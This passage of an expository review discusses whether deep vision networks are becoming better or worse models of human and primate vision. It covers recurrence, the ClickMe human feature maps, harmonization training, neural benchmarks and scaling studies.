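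The lack of a mask makes it even harder to tell what the answers given under the 500 ms deadline reflect. A reviewer argued that a mask would have strengthened the study by limiting recurrent processing. The preprint gives no reason for omitting one, and the concern that a mask could affect some kinds of picture more than others appears only in the published version. That concern is fair, but a deadline limits recurrent processing less effectively than a mask. Correct answers took 429 ms on average, while the brain's responses to animals and to other pictures already differ about 150 ms after a picture appears. Even allowing for the time to press a key, feedback could have contributed to many of the answers.

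Recordings from the brain give more direct evidence. In the two monkeys that Cauchoix and colleagues studied, an early signal unaffected by masking varied with the animals' accuracy and reaction times. The electrodes were over intermediate areas of the ventral stream, so first-pass information in those areas seems to contribute to fast decisions. The recordings do not rule out a contribution from higher areas.

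In 2019, Kohitij Kar and colleagues tested the role of recurrence in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical...*. They compared pictures that monkeys and people recognized but feedforward networks did not with pictures that the networks also recognized. In the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, enough information to identify the object appeared about 30 ms later for the pictures the networks missed. Feedforward networks predicted this late activity poorly, though very deep ones did better. Shallower networks with recurrent connections also did better, as one would expect if extra layers can substitute for extra processing time.

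Researchers have since tried to predict how long people take as well as what they answer. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023), Lore Goetschalckx, Serre and colleagues tracked how a recurrent network's uncertainty fell over successive steps and derived a measure that followed human reaction times in four tasks, including scene categorization. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports that the time a model spent on a picture correlated with human reaction times, though the correlation was only 0.15 among the 60% of pictures that people answered fastest.

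A network without loops can show a similar relation. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people picked the odd one out among views of three-dimensional objects. They took about 31 ms longer for each additional layer before a 24-layer network settled on the right answer. The correlation was 0.80 for averages over groups of trials, but only 0.16 after the researchers allowed for the network's confidence. People took between three and four seconds, long enough to move their eyes several times, so the result is weak evidence about answers given within half a second of a 50 ms flash.

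## Serre's later claims about networks and human vision

In *Deep Learning*, Serre (2019) used the Brown study's result in a wider assessment of machine vision. Convolutional networks had become good at predicting the activity of neurons in the ventral stream, but they had not consistently become better at predicting what people decide. Serre's main evidence was that two studies, one by Eberhardt and colleagues and one by Rajalingham and colleagues, had found that networks and people disagreed about individual pictures.

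Serre made a stronger claim about depth in the review than in the published 2016 paper. He wrote that the best networks were probably already deeper than the human visual system, and that people gain extra depth over time through recurrent processing. This is plausible if depth means the number of processing steps, but the 2016 result alone cannot support it, because the best-matching layer changed with the size of the network. Serre also noted that VGG networks did not predict neural activity significantly better than the shallower AlexNet. This suggests that extra depth had stopped helping, but it doesn't show that extra depth made networks worse models of vision.

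Over the next six years, Serre's group came to claim that networks were becoming worse models of human vision as they became more accurate. But the group attributed this more to how the networks were trained than to their depth.

### Two games for finding important features

Scores for individual pictures can show that people and a network disagree, but not what each relies on. The group therefore collected feature importance maps, which mark the parts of a picture that matter most for recognizing the object in it. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) describes Clicktionary, an online game for two players. One player saw a photograph and dragged a mouse over its most informative parts. The other started with a blank image, saw only the small squares that the first player uncovered, and typed guesses until one was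 right. Pairs scored better if they needed fewer squares. The group averaged the uncovered squares over many pairs to make a map for each picture.

People largely agreed about what mattered. When the researchers split the players into two random groups, the groups' maps correlated at 0.88 in an experiment with 46 players and 0.79 in one with 14. Agreement with VGG16 was much lower and depended on how the researchers made the network's map. A method that traces the network's answer back through its layers to the pixels gave a correlation of 0.33. One that measures how sensitive the answer is to changes in the picture gave 0.03. Because these two results differ, some of the mismatch between people and the network may come from the mapping method.

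Finding pairs of players was slow, so the group replaced the guessing player with a network. In this version, ClickMe, a round ended when the network recognized the object or after seven seconds. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues report in *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) that 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet pictures. On pictures used in both games, the ClickMe maps correlated strongly with those from Clicktionary, which suggests that players marked what they found informative themselves rather than what they had learned would help the network.

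The maps nearly always highlighted animals' faces, even on snakes, whose faces are not prominent. This fits the examples from the 2016 study, in which people did well on a cat facing the camera and VGG16 did better on snakes.

Players had several seconds to choose, so Linsley and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize objects at a glance from the chosen parts alone. They adapted the 2016 animal task for 120 new participants and hid most of each picture behind noise. People reached their best accuracy when the 6% of pixels ranked most important in ClickMe were visible. When the researchers revealed the parts that tend to attract attention during free viewing, people needed the full picture to do as well. The chosen parts are therefore enough for a fast decision, although people may also use other parts when they can see the whole picture.

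### Harmonization

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), Fel, Felipe and colleagues used the maps to compare people with 84 networks. They made each network's map from its gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then correlated this map with the human map and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from different groups of people.

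The most human-like network, DenseNet121, scored 38%, equivalent to an uncorrected correlation of about 0.25. Scores fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8% on ImageNet, but its maps scored only 22%, the same as those of BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. The researchers used the average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the middle of the picture, as a control. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched individual human maps better than this average did.

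In a second experiment, closer to the 2016 study, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. Fel and colleagues compared how accuracy rose for people and networks as more of the picture was visible. BagNet33 was the most human-like network, and more accurate networks again tended to be less human-like. Unlike Eberhardt and colleagues, they tested only each network's final answer, not its individual layers. Some of the mismatch could therefore arise in the last layers, where the 2016 study found that agreement with people fell.

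The group had already found that human maps could improve a network. In the ClickMe study, Linsley and colleagues added an attention module to a 50-layer network and trained the module to favour the parts that people had marked. The network's error rate fell from 53.9% to 49.3%, with both figures high because the training set was small. The maps did not help when the researchers applied them to the network's features without the module.

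Harmonization removes the need for a special module. It trains a network to classify pictures and, at the same time, to have a gradient that resembles the human map. Training minimizes the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(\phi))^{+} \right\rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers. In the second, $g$ is the network's map, $\phi$ is the human map, and $P_i$ shrinks and blurs a map to the $i$-th of $N$ scales, so the two must match in outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ standardizes the values in both maps, and the plus sign keeps only their above-average parts. The last term penalizes large weights $\theta$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

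The largest gain was for a vision transformer, whose match with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%. Its accuracy on ImageNet also improved by 4%. Harmonized networks also matched the separate Clicktionary maps better, and the harmonized transformer became more human-like in the 550-millisecond task. Training had used neither those maps nor that task, so these results mean more than the better match with ClickMe maps, which the training aimed for. The researchers had not changed the transformer's architecture, so its number of layers had not kept it from behaving more like people.

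In *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), a doctoral thesis supervised by Serre, Fel reports that maps showing where a network finds information were of little use to people trying to understand networks in complex cases. Fel suggests that this may be because the maps don't show what the network finds there. A person and a network could both depend on a dog's face while using different features of it, which is a reason for caution about evidence from maps.

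### Recordings from inferotemporal cortex

In 2019 Serre could still contrast networks' success in predicting neural activity with their poor match to human decisions. Four years later, the group reported that networks were getting worse at predicting neural activity too. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) started with Brain-Score, a public benchmark for predicting neural activity and behaviour. It fits a network's units to recordings from monkeys viewing some pictures, then tests how well they predict the responses to others. On three sets of recordings from inferotemporal cortex, networks had become worse at this as they improved on ImageNet.

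The researchers then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 pictures many times in different positions, which revealed the parts of each picture that drove each neuron. The more accurate networks again tended to predict the neurons less well. However, the paper's own example shows only a plateau, because a version of ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a much larger network with 84.9%.

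These recordings also cover only 95 neurons, all from areas chosen because they respond to faces, and ImageNet has no category for faces. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the result, but they point out that the neurons also responded to other objects and that the Brain-Score recordings showed the same trend.

The researchers considered two explanations for the decline. One was the depth hypothesis, that networks had grown deeper than the visual cortex, for which they cited the 2016 study. The other was that networks learn the wrong features because they are trained for accuracy on internet photographs. To test the second explanation, they harmonized six networks. These predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the others, so the researchers concluded that architecture was "far less of a problem" than training.

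This is good evidence that training matters, but it does not fully rule out depth as a factor. Ruling it out would require harmonizing shallow and deep networks in the same way and checking whether the deep ones still did worse.

The decline also cannot simply be another form of the 2016 result, because Linsley and colleagues scored each network by the layer that best predicted the neurons. If a network's last layers had become less like biological vision, that would not lower its score as long as an earlier layer still matched well.

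### From layers to whole networks

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) generalised from the neural recordings and the feature maps. On three benchmarks, networks' alignment with primate vision rose with their accuracy up to a point, then levelled off or fell.

On Brain-Score's recordings from inferotemporal cortex, the turning point was at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The second benchmark used recordings that show which parts of a picture drive each neuron, and it covered about 370 networks. On a corrected version of ImageNet, 111 of them were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. On the third benchmark, the ClickMe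 maps, the best-aligned network was one trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures, and more accurate networks were much less aligned.

The trend lines follow the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy. This is a sensible way to estimate how well aligned a model can be, but it can exaggerate a decline among the most accurate networks, because the best of four networks will usually score lower than the best of a hundred. A decline among the 111 networks at human level is therefore better evidence than the results of the top four.

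Linsley, Feng and Serre also tested which features of the networks explained how well they matched the neurons. Among the less accurate networks, accuracy and the amount of training data both helped explain the match. Among the more accurate ones, none of the features they tested, including the number of layers, explained the differences. If excessive depth were the main cause of the decline, the number of layers should have mattered among the more accurate networks.

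The 2016 study anticipated only part of this. It showed that more accurate processing can agree less with people, but it compared successive layers within a network, while the 2025 paper compares whole networks. Neither result implies the other. For example, newer networks could become less human-like even if agreement rose through the last layer of each one. The 2016 study tested only three networks, so it could hardly have established a trend across networks. It also measured people's quick decisions, whereas the three 2025 benchmarks measure neurons and important features.

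Linsley, Feng and Serre trace the "early hints" of the problem to work by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, published in March 2016, three months before the Brown preprint. Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer recognize the object. A tiny reduction could make recognition drop sharply. The share of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average between the last recognizable version and the next, while the fall for computer models was only 0.14.

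That contrast partly reflects the choice of pictures. Funke and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, note that the researchers had used people's failures to choose which versions to show both people and networks. When other researchers used a network to find the critical versions, the network showed a fairly large drop and people a small one. Linsley, Feng and Serre accept that the original study was small and limited, and present ClickMe as their response.

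The 2016 Brown study plays no part in the preprint's argument and does not seem to be among its more than 130 references. Serre's group had cited the study in all the earlier papers on maps and neurons, sometimes for its method and sometimes for the idea that networks had become too deep. By 2025 the group no longer needed that idea, and its own results had weakened the case for it.

### Errors and scale

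Evidence about errors, which the 2016 study measured, mostly points the other way. Linsley, Feng and Serre acknowledge that as networks have become more accurate, their decisions have come to agree better with people's, partly because both make fewer mistakes and partly because their mistakes have become more similar. One of the papers they cite for this is Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, which compared people and networks on distorted pictures.

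Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouping the distortions by how hard they made the pictures for people. Models trained on images together with text were the most consistently human-like. On moderately distorted pictures, when both a model and a person were wrong, several models gave the same wrong answer almost as often as another person would. But people still overlapped more with each other than with any model in which pictures they got wrong. The more human-like errors are compatible with the large gap that the Brown study found, but they do not fit a general claim that better networks are worse models of people.

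Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, separated behaviour from neural activity. Most earlier comparisons, including those by Serre's group, used networks that different teams had trained in different ways. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 themselves, varying the size of the network and the number of pictures. They fitted curves to the scores, where 1 is a perfect match and $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations:

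$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

The match with behaviour keeps improving towards 1, while the match with neurons levels off at 0.48. This reverses the contrast Serre drew in 2019, when networks seemed to match neurons better than they matched decisions. But the match with behaviour improves very slowly. With an exponent of 0.06, halving the remaining gap takes $2^{1/0.06}$, or about 100,000, times as much computation, so a perfect match is a projection far beyond the networks tested.

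The neural result supports the 2025 paper's claim that progress has stopped, but not its claim that progress has reversed. One possible reason for the difference is that Gokce and Schrimpf kept training methods more uniform. If alignment levels off when only size and data change, but falls among networks collected from many teams, something about how those teams trained the most accurate networks may be causing the decline. That would fit the harmonization results better than an explanation based on depth. Networks with recurrent connections had an advantage when training data were scarce, but it faded as the data increased.

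Neural scores may also overstate how closely networks resemble the brain, at every level of accuracy. A large network has so many units that some combination of them may predict a neuron well even if most of the units resemble nothing in the brain. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested this by also using neurons to predict the networks' features. They used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings. The networks predicted monkeys' neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' features less well. There was no such imbalance between one monkey's neurons and another's. The features that matched the brain also predicted human behaviour better than the others did, so a network can contain a good partial model of human vision alongside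 much that people do not use.
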